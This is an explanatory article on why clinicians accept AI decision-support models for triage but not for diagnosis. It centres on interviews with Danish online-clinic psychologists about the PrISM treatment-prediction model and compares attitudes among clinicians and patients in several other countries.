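# Conditional trust in clinical decision-support AI: why screeners accept a model for triage but not for diagnosis

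## What do screening, triage and diagnosis ask of a model?

Clinical decision-support AI is software that uses a patient's records, such as a scan or questionnaire answers, to compute a prediction for a clinician. The model is the part of the software that computes the prediction. It may predict that a mammogram shows cancer, or that a person needs treatment for panic rather than depression. Whether clinicians act on these predictions depends partly on whether they trust the model.

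Clinicians' trust in a model is often conditional. It may hold only for certain tasks, cases or levels of certainty, or only with certain safeguards. Many clinicians, for example, would let a model help sort patients but would not let it diagnose them. Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic took roughly this position in interviews for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). Whether the position is sensible depends on what sorting and diagnosing involve, and on how useful a prediction is in each.

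### From application to treatment

Screening means checking many people, most of whom lack the condition or need being looked for, to find those who should be examined further. The British government's public guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition and are offered further investigation. Triage means deciding which patient a clinician sees next, how soon, and which clinician that should be, without settling what is wrong. Diagnosis is a committed judgement of what condition a patient has, which can serve as a basis for treatment. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) treats diagnosis as a separate step after the test and referral, partly to identify people the test flagged by mistake.

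Internetpsykiatrien, the clinic in the Danish study, does all of this online. It is part of the public health service and offers adults anywhere in Denmark free treatment for mild to moderate depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias. Kelly and colleagues wrote four fictional patients for their interviews, and the case of one of them, John, can illustrate how the steps follow each other. John is a 42-year-old unemployed accountant. He has sudden attacks of intense fear with chest tightness and dizziness, often while driving or in crowded shops, and thinks he is having a heart attack. He has begun to avoid long car rides, his mood is low, and he has one or two drinks in the evening to calm down.

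John applies on the clinic's website and needs no referral from a doctor. *Implementing a revised online screening tool in a routine care online clinic* (2023) lists the application's full contents. He answers standard questionnaires on depression, panic, social anxiety and phobias, and describes in his own words why he is applying. He also answers questions about circumstances that would exclude him. Fixed rules reject any applicant who reports, for example, bipolar disorder or more than 20 units of alcohol a week, without a psychologist reading the form. John drinks in the evenings but stays under that limit. In the six months after the clinic introduced these rules in November 2019, they turned away 200 of 821 applicants.

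A psychologist now reads the application and decides whether to invite John to a video interview. The clinician who makes this first decision is called the screener. The decision also involves triage, because a form that suggests a risk of suicide leads to a telephone call and, where appropriate, to help elsewhere. The screener only needs to judge that John plausibly has something the clinic treats, and does not have to know whether it is panic disorder or a depression that brings anxiety with it. In the interview, the psychologist checks his symptoms against the criteria of the International Classification of Diseases and diagnoses a specific disorder, because each disorder has its own treatment programme. John then works through his programme for 12 weeks, with written support from a psychologist.

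The clinic received 3,796 applications in 2024, according to Region Hovedstaden's *Internetpsykiatrien*, a briefing from the Copenhagen region. It offered 2,721 of the applicants an interview and 1,304 treatment. The applicants are hardly "apparently healthy", the phrase in the British guide, but the word "screening" fits because about two thirds of them were never offered treatment. The interviews are the clinic's most expensive task, and applicants have to queue for them. In 2025 an applicant waited 3.25 days for a decision on the form and 25 days for the interview, according to eMHIC's *Internetpsykiatrien*, an entry in the directory of an international network for digital mental health.

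### Where a model can stand in the chain

A model could have a role at several points in John's case. These roles differ in what the model does, and even more in who looks at the case afterwards.

| Role of the model | What it does | Who looks at the case afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Puts the cases that seem urgent at the front | A clinician looks at every case, at some of them later |
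| Flagging cases | Marks the cases that seem to need attention | A clinician looks at the flagged cases, and in cautious set-ups at the others too |
| Second reader | Adds a judgement to that of a clinician who reads the same case | The clinician, and often a colleague if the two judgements differ |
| Deciding clear cases alone | Moves a patient forward or turns the patient away, and leaves the other cases to a human | The clinician at the next stage for patients who move forward; nobody for those turned away |
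| Naming the condition | Supplies the diagnosis | The clinician who treats the patient, if that clinician reopens the question |

Deferral means handing a case to a human instead of deciding it. Ruling a patient in means moving them forward because a condition seems present, and ruling them out means stopping because it seems absent. If a model wrongly rules John in, the psychologist who interviews him can discover the mistake, but if it wrongly rules him out, he meets no one who could. The clinic's fixed rules already have this weakness. The clinic kept no data on the 200 applicants the rules excluded, so nobody can check how many it could have helped.

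The label "triage tool" is a poor guide to risk. Health Education England, then the training body for the English health service, interviewed experts on AI in health care. They expected clinicians to be more comfortable with tools that bring certain cases forward for urgent review without changing any patient's clinical care. On the same account, a triage tool that leaves some patients without any review by a clinician is grouped with autonomous AI as high-risk.

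The same output can be used for triage or diagnosis. The Danish model computes a probability for each of four treatments, one per disorder. A screener who sees "panic disorder, 85%" can take it as grounds for an interview, which is triage. If a clinic started John on the panic programme because of that result, it would be using the result as a diagnosis.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. A clinician with a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to have the condition. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested.

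Suppose that 1,000 people take a test and 10 of them have the disease. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10 people who are ill and misses one. Of the 990 who are well it clears 891 and flags 99. That makes 108 flags, of which 9 are right:

positive predictive value = 9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

This result is useful for triage, because a clinician who examines only the flagged people has 108 to see instead of 1,000 and still finds nine of the ten who are ill. The same test would be far too unreliable for diagnosis, because eleven out of every twelve people treated because of a flag alone would not have the disease.

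The same is true of real instruments. Scores on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire in the clinic's application form, range from 0 to 27. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis that found 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity at a cut-off of 10. Of the 44,503 participants in the accuracy studies used in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, 10% had major depression. At those rates, about 39% of people who score 10 or more would have major depression.

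People who apply to a clinic for anxiety and depression are more likely to be ill than people picked at random. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* gives the example of a depression test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. When 10% of the people tested have the disorder, the test's positive predictive value is 40%, and about 1% of the people it clears are ill. When 45% have the disorder, these figures rise to about 83% and 9%. Higher prevalence therefore makes a flag a better reason to move someone forward, but it also makes a clear result a worse reason to turn someone away.

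Clinicians often get this arithmetic wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians the sensitivity and specificity of several tests and the prevalence of each disease, and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. One question concerned a prostate test that is positive in 86% of men with cancer, which is easily mistaken for an 86% chance that a man with a positive result has cancer. 80% of the physicians answered this question wrongly. The sample was small, and on questions like this one only the exact value, allowing for rounding, counted as correct. Still, across all the questions, the physicians' confident wrong answers outweighed their confident right ones. Someone who hears that a model "detects 90% of cases" can easily make the same mistake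 and assume that a patient it flags has a 90% chance of being ill.

### How sure the model is

A questionnaire score is either above or below a cut-off, while many models also give a probability with their prediction. Confidence is the probability a model gives to its prediction, such as 85% for panic disorder, and is separate from how confident the clinician feels. Uncertainty is how imprecise that probability is, and designers often show it as the spread of repeated predictions for the same patient. Uncertainty is low if a patient's repeated predictions all fall between 83% and 87%, and high if they range from 50% to 99%. A prediction has certainty when its confidence is high and its uncertainty is low.

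These figures are of little use without calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In Health Education England's example, predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, the model is poorly calibrated, which is common, particularly in deep neural networks. Calibration is measured across many cases, so even a well-calibrated model can make a confident but wrong prediction about a patient who differs from those in its training data. This can happen, for instance, with a chest X-ray of a patient who has had a lobe of a lung removed, if the training data included no such images.

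Certainty also differs from case clarity, which is how plainly the record points a human reader to one decision. John's own account of his attacks might make his case clear to any psychologist, while a model that receives only his questionnaire scores and personal details, as the Danish one does, is uncertain between two disorders. A model can also be certain about a case that a human reader finds unclear.

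### Trust, reliance and capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which in a clinic means acting on the model's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, time and the operator's confidence in their own skill. Operators may leave a system they trust switched off because they have no time to engage it, and a screener with a full inbox may follow a model that she doubts. Interviews like the Danish ones therefore show mainly what clinicians trust a model to do, and finding out what they rely on it for requires observing their decisions.

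The aim is appropriate reliance rather than more trust: people follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when their automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. One failure of appropriate reliance is automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong output, or misses what the machine fails to flag, when they would have done better unaided.

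It is easier to rely on a system appropriately when trust matches what the system can do, and Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to match. It can be too high or too low overall. It can have poor resolution, meaning that it changes little even when capability differs a lot, as when a screener treats a 60% prediction much like a 95% one. It can also lack functional or temporal specificity. When functional specificity is high, people trust each function of a system according to what that function can do. When temporal specificity is high, their trust changes as the situation changes.

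A clinician who accepts a model for triage but not for diagnosis, or only for clear cases, has highly specific trust. That is a good sign, but it does not show that the clinician has chosen the right uses. The choice is right only if the model is more dependable, or its mistakes are easier to catch, in the accepted uses than in the refused ones.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as the belief that a model will keep to a particular contract, and distinguishes two sources of it. Intrinsic trust comes from following the model's reasoning and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning, much as patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's track record, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. An explanation justifies intrinsic trust only if it shows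 how the model actually reached its output. A track record is good evidence only if the past cases resemble the future ones, so a record of sorting applicants correctly is weak evidence that a model can diagnose them.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. Trust caused by an attractive interface is unwarranted, even if the model is good. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. Warranted trust should rise or fall with the model's ability.

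## What did the Danish screeners accept, and what did they refuse?

The five psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed were willing to let a model send some applicants straight to an interview, but they did not want it to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. They also set conditions, several of which concern information the model does not have. Their position is harder to defend than it first appears, because the model had learned a different task from the one they would give it.

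### The interviews

The interviews took place over two days at Internetpsykiatrien's offices in Odense. Five of the screening team's nine members took part, two women and three men with a mean age of about 36. All five screen applications and then interview the applicants, so they have first-hand experience of both sorting and diagnosing. None had used an AI tool in clinical work, but four had tried generative AI in their private lives. Kelly and colleagues call them P1 to P5.

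Each psychologist sat with one researcher for up to an hour. The researcher asked what they thought of AI in health care, then introduced the model and explained terms such as confidence and uncertainty. In the main part of the session, the psychologist thought aloud while opening a fictional patient's record, saying which treatment they would choose, asking the model for a prediction and exploring the explanation. The researcher ended with questions about trust, such as whether it would help to see how often the model had been right in similar cases.

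John was one of four patients. Jane has a persistent low mood and a fear of social situations, either of which could be her main problem. Susan is depressed and worries constantly, and Mark is afraid of bridges and heights. Kelly and colleagues wrote a life story for each patient but withheld it until after the interview. During the session the psychologists had only questionnaire answers and personal details, whereas in their daily work they also read what the applicant has written. John's story plainly describes panic disorder, but P1, who had only the scores, wanted the case reviewed because the free text might clarify it or reveal something the questionnaires had missed.

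Two researchers analysed the interviews separately. One was Anthony Kelly, who designs decision-support tools and is the first author of the paper that introduced the model. The other practises psychology and paid most attention to patient safety and the clinic's routines. They used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the analyst's perspective as part of the interpretation. In keeping with this method, they did not measure their agreement or ask the psychologists to check the findings.

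### How the model works

In *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025) present the Probabilistic Integrated Scoring Model (PrISM). They built it to resemble how clinicians already use questionnaires, which is to add up the answers and compare the totals.

It uses 71 answers from six questionnaires. Five cover depression, general anxiety, panic, social anxiety and phobias, and the sixth, on quality of life, supplies three of the answers. It also uses eight facts about the applicant: education, source of income, alcohol use, drug use, psychiatric medication, any earlier diagnosis of a phobia, any earlier diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and the treatment applied for.

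The first step turns the answers to each questionnaire into a score. An ordinary questionnaire score counts every answer equally. PrISM multiplies each answer (a) by a weight (w) that it has learned from past patients:

learned score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where no weight is negative

Training pushes the weights of unhelpful questions towards zero. The learned score for general anxiety, for example, depends almost entirely on two of its seven questions, one about trouble relaxing and one about being unable to stop worrying.

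In the second step, the model computes a total for each of the four treatments from the learned scores and the eight facts. These weights can be negative, so a high score for social anxiety can count against panic. A formula then converts the four totals into probabilities that add up to 100%. If P, D, S and F are the totals for panic disorder, depression, social phobia and specific phobia, then:

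probability of panic treatment = e^P / (e^P + e^D + e^S + e^F)

Suppose John's totals are 3 for panic, 1 for depression, 0 for social phobia and −1 for specific phobia. The formula gives 83% for panic, 11% for depression, 4% for social phobia and 2% for specific phobia. The software repeats the calculation 100 times, randomly switching off a few of the model's connections each time, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results.

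Kelly and colleagues had records of 1,068 adults who applied between November 2019 and December 2022. They trained the model on three quarters of the records and tested it on the other 267. For 207 of those patients (78%), the treatment with the highest probability was the one the clinic had chosen.

| Clinic's choice | Model: depression | Model: panic disorder | Model: social phobia | Model: specific phobia |
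|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 72 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Panic disorder | 10 | 69 | 8 | 3 |
| Social phobia | 13 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Specific phobia | 0 | 2 | 1 | 21 |

The model did best on specific phobia, where it matched the clinic in 88% of cases, and worst on social phobia, with 70%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for the four treatments, was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for a model that always predicted depression. The area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across the four treatments. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of a treatment to a random patient who received it than to a random patient who received a different treatment, so random guessing would score 0.5.

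These are good results for a model that uses only a form. Still, its choice differed from the clinic's for more than one patient in five, and 40 of the 60 differences were between depression and either panic disorder or social phobia. Many patients have both depression and an anxiety disorder, so psychologists also find these choices the hardest. Kelly and colleagues did not test how often a screener with the same answers would have chosen the same treatment, so it is hard to say how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the form.

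The screen has three parts. The top part shows a violin plot for each treatment, which is thickest at the probabilities the repeated calculations produced most often. A compact shape far to the right means a confident prediction with little uncertainty. The middle part lists the features that count for and against a treatment, and the user can ask for this explanation for any of the four. The bottom part shows the patient's answers to a chosen questionnaire. In one example, the prediction is depression, and the main reasons are the PHQ-9 score, the fact that the applicant did not know which treatment to apply for, and part of the phobia questionnaire.

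### How the psychologists came to trust it

Kelly and colleagues describe a "trust journey" in four stages. The psychologists first considered what the model might do for them, then tried to understand how it worked, then judged whether to rely on it, and finally decided where to use it and with what safeguards.

The screeners began with some goodwill, hoping the model would speed up screening, apply the same standard to everyone and leave them more time for clinical work. P2 thought it might counteract prejudice, and P1 worried more about colleagues giving a single raised score too much weight than about an algorithm doing so. They found the violin plots easy to read, though they tended to mix up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty". The lists of features also helped, because they referred to questionnaires the psychologists use every day. In Mark's case, an explanation drew attention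 to an answer that several of them had overlooked.

The order of the stages deserves little weight. The interview guide moved from general attitudes to the prediction, the explanation and then trust, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the sequence they found.

The psychologists said they trusted the model mainly because it agreed with them. P1 had seen nothing that clashed with their own clinical judgement. P4 trusted it more after using it because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". After a few agreements, P2 disagreed with part of an explanation but did not trust the model any less.

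This is fairly weak evidence that the model deserves trust. PrISM learned from the choices of the clinic's own psychologists, so it should agree with members of the same team most of the time, including where the team shares a mistaken habit. Four prepared cases are also too few to reveal an error rate of one in five, because a user would see no errors about 40% of the time.

The explanations give somewhat better support. They use the same weights as the prediction, so they describe the actual calculation, as Jacovi and colleagues require of an explanation meant to justify trust. But they do not explain why an item matters, and P5 wanted at least a guess. Some of the weights would be hard to explain to a clinician. In the design paper by Kelly and colleagues, drug use is the strongest factor against panic treatment, which may reflect who applies or whom the clinic accepts rather than anything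 about panic.

The explanations can also change when someone retrains the model. When Kelly and colleagues trained it 30 times, the feature that counted most towards depression was the PHQ-9 score in 21 runs and an earlier diagnosis of depression in the other nine. Both are reasonable, but a screener who felt that the model's explanations matched their own reasoning might find them a little different after an update.

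### The conditions

The psychologists' first condition was that the model be certain. P4 said of screening, "I would probably trust it, especially if it's certain", and would spend longer on a case if the model was uncertain. Only P1 suggested a figure, and thought a probability of 70% might be enough if there was little uncertainty. P1 also said that the probability hardly mattered and that the team should review any case where the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much. These two rules can conflict, because a prediction of 55% with a narrow spread and no overlap with the others would fail the first but pass the second. A threshold of 70% also makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, and neither balanced accuracy nor the AUC measures calibration.

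The second condition was that the case should be clear. P3 did not want to spend time on "the clear yeses" and said that "they can just go straight to our screening interviews". If a psychologist has to read the application to decide whether the case is clear, the model saves little time. If the model decides, a clear case is one the model is certain about, and the second condition adds nothing to the first.

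Three more conditions concern what the model leaves out. P3 wanted to know that the model took suicide risk into account, because "we cannot have someone with a high suicidal risk". P3 also pointed out that a prediction of depression does not indicate its severity. All five psychologists considered the lack of free text a serious limitation. P2 said the applicant's own words are "where we get the most information", and P4 would not be comfortable without them. P5 described applications in which the scores point to a clear-cut depression but the text shows that the person is asking for something the clinic does not offer.

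These three conditions cover much of what a screener does. Tarp, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Therapist perceptions of the implementation of a new screening procedure* that the clinic invites applicants to an interview unless the form clearly indicates a reason to exclude them, such as severe depression or anxiety, a raised risk of suicide, a personality disorder or treatment elsewhere. The screener mainly looks for these reasons and can leave the choice between panic disorder and depression for later. PrISM uses the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm only as one input for predicting which of the four treatments fits. A worrying answer changes the probability of depression treatment but does not trigger an alarm.

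A safe version of P3's proposal would therefore need a separate check for suicide risk, a measure of severity and a way to read the free text. Kelly and colleagues plan to add this text to the model. Until then a psychologist would have to read it, which is already a good part of the screening.

The sixth condition was that the model should only move people forward. P5 had fewer ethical worries as long as "it confirms and does not reject", and thought it would be problematic to limit people's access to treatment based on automatic AI responses. P4 pointed out that moving someone forward has a downside too, because an applicant may open up to a psychologist for an hour and then hear that the clinic cannot help, for a reason they had already given in their application.

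The clinic already rejects some applicants automatically, through fixed rules in its form. All seven therapists whom Tarp and colleagues interviewed considered the new form an improvement, partly because it quickly directs unsuitable applicants to their own doctor. This need not contradict P5. The rules act on facts that applicants state about themselves, such as a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and anyone can see why the form turned them away, whereas a model would infer from a pattern of answers that a person is unsuitable. The therapists' approval of the form suggests that the objection is to rejection by inference, not to every rejection without a human reader.

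None of these safeguards would make the model acceptable for diagnosis. P2 thought it reasoned in "the same way as a Screener does", but not as a clinician would. P2 could imagine the clinic soon using something like it to screen automatically, but would not trust it to make a diagnosis.

Kelly and colleagues present these conditions as the group's position, but most of them are based on remarks by one or two people. P2 made the remark about diagnosis, P5 made the one about never rejecting, and P3 proposed skipping the screener for clear cases. Kelly and colleagues explicitly attribute only the concern about free text to all five. Their method does not involve counting who holds which view, so it is possible that no single psychologist would have agreed with the whole list.

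### What the model learned to predict

The psychologists were most willing to hand over the decision about whether to invite someone to an interview. P2 was right that PrISM works from roughly the information a screener has, apart from the free text, but it learned to predict a later decision, the clinic's choice of treatment. The clinic makes that choice only after the interview and, if anything is unclear, a discussion among colleagues.

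Applicants whom the clinic turned away seem to be missing from the data. Kelly and colleagues do not state this outright in the design paper, but each of the 1,068 records is labelled with one of the four treatments, and a rejected applicant has no treatment to record. *Choosing the right treatment* (2024) presents another model built on data from the same clinic and period, and its outcome is also the treatment the clinic prescribed, with the same four options.

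*Implementing a revised online screening tool in a routine care online clinic* covers the first six months after the clinic introduced its new form. In that time, the clinic interviewed 378 applicants and referred 162 of them to treatment. The other 216 (57%) had passed both the fixed rules and a screener's review, but turned out to be unsuitable or did not go on to treatment for another reason. In 2024, the clinic again offered treatment to fewer than half of the people it had offered an interview, according to figures from Region Hovedstaden.

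PrISM cannot identify these people, because its four probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose another applicant's totals are each five points lower than John's: −2 for panic, −4 for depression, −5 for social phobia and −6 for specific phobia. The formula again gives 83% for panic, because it depends only on the differences between the totals. Someone with bipolar disorder, or with no disorder at all, would also receive four probabilities that add up to 100%, and one of them might be high. A confident prediction of panic treatment therefore means only that panic treatment is likely if the clinic would treat the applicant at all.

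A wide spread in the repeated predictions might still indicate that an applicant is unlike the patients in the training data, since a model should ideally be less certain about such people. Kelly and colleagues describe testing this as an important next step, so there is no evidence yet that a screener could rely on it.

PrISM therefore cannot pick out the "clear yeses" that P3 had in mind, only applicants whose treatment would be clear if they were suitable. The psychologists' interest in certainty does not change this. If the clinic sent all of these applicants to an interview, the fixed rules and any added safety checks would do the screening, and the model would add very little. A model for P3's purpose would have to learn from people the clinic interviewed and then declined, and the clinic has records of them.

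The interviews would not have revealed this problem, because all four fictional patients had a condition that the clinic treats. The psychologists never saw how the model handles an applicant the clinic should turn away.

The refusal to let the model diagnose is better justified, because the clinic's choice of treatment combines a diagnosis with a judgement about priorities and the patient's own wishes, and questionnaire answers contain only part of that. The reason is not that diagnosis is further from what the model learned. Going by the test results, a clinic that started treatment based on the model's output would choose differently from its own psychologists for about 22% of patients, though not all of these differences would be mistakes. *Choosing the right treatment* describes a patient to whom the other model gave a 67% probability of panic treatment and 33% of treatment for a specific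 phobia. The clinic treated the phobia, possibly because that was what the patient wanted help with. In other cases, a psychologist may treat depression first because it would stop the patient from working on their anxiety, or treat the anxiety first because it seems to have caused the depression.

Both models may be more useful for narrowing the options than for choosing between them. The one in *Choosing the right treatment* ranked the clinic's choice first for 67% of test patients and in its top two for 90%. A psychologist about to interview John could use a result like "panic disorder, possibly depression" to decide what to ask about. Kelly and colleagues suggest this use for PrISM in their design paper, alongside screening. This use would bring the model closer to diagnosis than P2 might like, but it matches what the model learned, and the psychologist could correct the model.

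### How far five interviews go

Five people are a small sample, even if they make up more than half of the clinic's screening team. Kelly and colleagues justify the number partly by citing a review that found five users are enough to identify about 80% of a product's usability problems. The five screeners therefore probably found most of what is confusing about the screen, such as a bar chart that P1 considered misleading because the questionnaires have different maximum scores. But the review's finding doesn't show that five colleagues who share a workplace and a way of screening hold the range of views that clinicians have about trust.

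The screeners' goodwill probably mattered as well. Kelly and colleagues suggest that more sceptical clinicians might have judged the same features more critically, and that early agreement with the model may encourage confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice what supports their existing views.

The psychologists received no figures on the model's accuracy. P2 said, "I don't know how reliable or valid the model is", but still thought it would improve on the current system. The study therefore illustrates how trust can form from an attractive and understandable interface. It cannot show whether that trust was warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because nobody made the model better or worse to see whether the psychologists' trust would change.

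Most importantly, the psychologists were describing what they would do. They had used the prototype for less than an hour, with no queue of applicants and no real patients at risk. Even their colleagues' impressions of screening they had already done were unreliable. Four of the seven therapists Tarp and colleagues interviewed believed they had found more applicants suitable for treatment since the new form came in. One thought the share of interviewed applicants who were offered treatment had risen from about 40% to almost all. In the clinic's records, the share referred to treatment fell from 53% in the six months before the change to 43% in the six months after.

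## Do other clinicians and patients draw the line in the same place?

Many clinicians outside Denmark would also rather let AI triage patients than diagnose them. Some groups draw the line elsewhere. Patients at one German hospital, for example, much preferred AI in diagnosis to AI in triage. Most of these clinicians and patients want a clinician to review the case before any final decision.

### Mental health clinicians in other countries

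*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) is a scoping review of 35 studies on what psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, nurses and other mental health staff think of AI. Scoping reviews map the research on a subject without grading its quality. About half of the 35 studies used surveys, and most of the others used interviews.

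In these studies, clinicians' acceptance depended on what the AI was used for, how much oversight they kept and how much clinical risk they saw. They were happiest to use it for paperwork, such as case notes and session summaries. They also saw promise in screening, triage, monitoring and decision support. They were more cautious about diagnostic and treatment decisions, crisis response and any direct interaction between the AI and patients.

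This looks much like the Danish position, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hudson and colleagues group screening and triage with monitoring and decision support, and diagnosis with treatment and crisis response, so they have no separate result for each task. They cite seven studies for the promising uses and six others for the uses that call for caution. The review therefore doesn't show that the same clinicians would accept AI for triage and refuse it for diagnosis.

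The two lists also differ in the kind of AI studied. Five of the seven favourable studies covered decision-support tools, which include the Danish model, while four of the six cautious ones covered chatbots or other generative AI. Some of the caution about diagnosis may therefore be caution about chatbots. Many of the clinicians had never used AI for clinical work, so, like the Danish screeners, they were mostly judging tools they had not yet depended on.

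### Raising a question or settling it

Five Chinese clinicians drew the line closest to where the Danish screeners did. In *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed people a video of a conversational AI testing someone's memory and other mental abilities, then asked how such a system should screen for disorders like Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians, who worked in neurology and neurorehabilitation, would let the AI tell a person that they may have early signs of decline and should see a doctor. But they wanted a strict ban on diagnosis, because a diagnosis rests on several formal examinations, and sometimes on brain scans, while the AI would have only the answers to its own questions. The Danish screeners similarly complained about a model that could not read what applicants wrote.

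Hu and colleagues also interviewed 24 people aged 60 or over and seven family carers. People in both groups wanted a diagnosis straight away. This is understandable, since several said hospital visits meant a long trip or a long wait, and one woman stayed away because she would have to queue to register. If the AI only advises people to see a doctor, they still have to go to hospital to find out what is wrong.

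Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. Many were more comfortable with AI that screens or detects patterns, because a clinician who checks the case afterwards can catch a false alarm. They were less comfortable when a mistake could lead directly to treatment. One said, "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it," and would let AI flag an abnormal heart tracing (ECG) but not say which drug to prescribe.

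Diagnosis can fall on either side of this line. A doctor in his second year of emergency medicine liked the idea of an AI that tells him to consider a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, when he might have missed it. That suggestion goes beyond triage because it concerns what is wrong with the patient, but it leaves him to investigate and decide. He would presumably object if the AI's answer replaced the investigation.

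The Jordanian clinicians were also more wary of confident models than the Danish screeners were. The Danes would trust a model more when it was certain, whereas 17 of the 22 people in Jordan worried about AI that is wrong but sounds confident. A surgeon explained that one can often hear uncertainty in a junior doctor's voice, and that a junior doctor may not dare to question a confident machine. Either attitude can be reasonable, depending on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Several Jordanians first wanted evidence that a model performed well in their own hospitals, but the Danish screeners had come to like theirs without seeing any accuracy figures. An infectious disease specialist pointed out that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a model trained on American prescriptions could give bad advice in Jordan.

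### Filtering out and ruling out

Clinicians who look for melanoma had doubts about letting AI discard cases, similar to the Danish reluctance to let a model reject anyone. Partridge (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 of them, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Seven were melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and pick out the suspicious spots for a dermatologist. The group had these doubts even though 25 of the 30 had used AI for skin imaging in research or in their clinics.

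An AI that filtered out the harmless spots would be doing triage. Several dermatologists and general practitioners liked the idea because it would save them time, but many of the clinicians doubted that current tools were accurate enough to defer to. If the AI wrongly discards a melanoma, the dermatologist may never look at it, which is the same risk as with a rejected applicant in Denmark.

When making their own decisions, the experienced clinicians cared more about when they saw the AI's output than about which task it was for. They preferred to make up their minds first and then use the AI as a check. A general practitioner described steps to ensure that someone examined every patient before running the AI, and a dermatologist warned that running it too early would distort one's own judgement. One dermatologist would still cut out a suspicious-looking spot even if the AI called it benign.

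Dutch cardiologists were more open to ARGUS, a tool designed only to rule out disease. It uses the routine records of people with chest complaints to find those who are unlikely to have coronary artery disease and might not need a scan. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 cardiologists and trainees and 20 patients about it in 2020 and 2021. Both groups generally thought it would be useful as a supplement to the doctor's judgement. The patients may have been more favourable than most, since they had all taken part in the wider ARGUS study.

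The Danish objection to rejection might not apply here, because a patient whom ARGUS classifies as low-risk is already seeing a cardiologist, who can order a scan anyway. Ten of the 11 cardiologists also thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision.

The interviews also raised a practical problem with ruling people out. Seven of the cardiologists and ten of the patients worried that a low-risk result would not reassure people with symptoms enough to stop them wanting the scan. One patient said it would be hard to trust the result while the symptoms continued. If most patients feel this way, ARGUS could be accurate and still prevent few scans.

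### Patients who preferred diagnosis to triage

The strongest evidence against a general preference for triage comes from Germany. In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026) gave a paper questionnaire to patients with MRI appointments at Aachen's university hospital between December 2022 and October 2023. Of the 198 who completed it, 161 had a version that asked them to tick the areas in which they favoured AI.

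| Area | Patients in favour |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 87.2% |
| Support during procedures | 64.7% |
| Treatment decisions | 54.5% |
| Order in which patients are seen | 25.0% |
| Selection of patients | 17.3% |

Baldus and colleagues count the last two areas as triage, and 28.2% of patients ticked at least one of them. Even among people who generally supported AI in medicine, 69 of 95 did not want it used for triage.

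Much of the apparent conflict between what these patients want and what the Danish screeners want comes from the word "diagnostics". Someone can favour AI in "diagnostics" without wanting it to diagnose alone. When Baldus and colleagues asked patients how they wanted their own diagnosis made, every option left the decision to the doctor, who could ignore the AI's result, use it when unsure or always use it. People waiting for an MRI scan may well have imagined software that helps a radiologist read the images. A Danish screener could support that and still refuse to let a model decide that John has panic disorder.

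"Triage" also meant different things to the two groups. The Danish screeners were thinking of a model that sends clear cases on to an interview, while the Aachen patients were asked about selecting patients, which suggests that some people would miss out. The psychologist who did not want a model to reject anyone might also have left that box empty. The 17.3% is therefore poor evidence of a disagreement about AI.

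The 25.0% for ordering patients is harder to explain away. Everyone in a queue eventually sees a clinician, and Health Education England's experts had expected clinicians to be relatively comfortable with tools that only bring urgent cases forward. Patients may feel differently because each patient who moves up the queue makes someone else wait longer, while a clinician sees the same people whatever the order.

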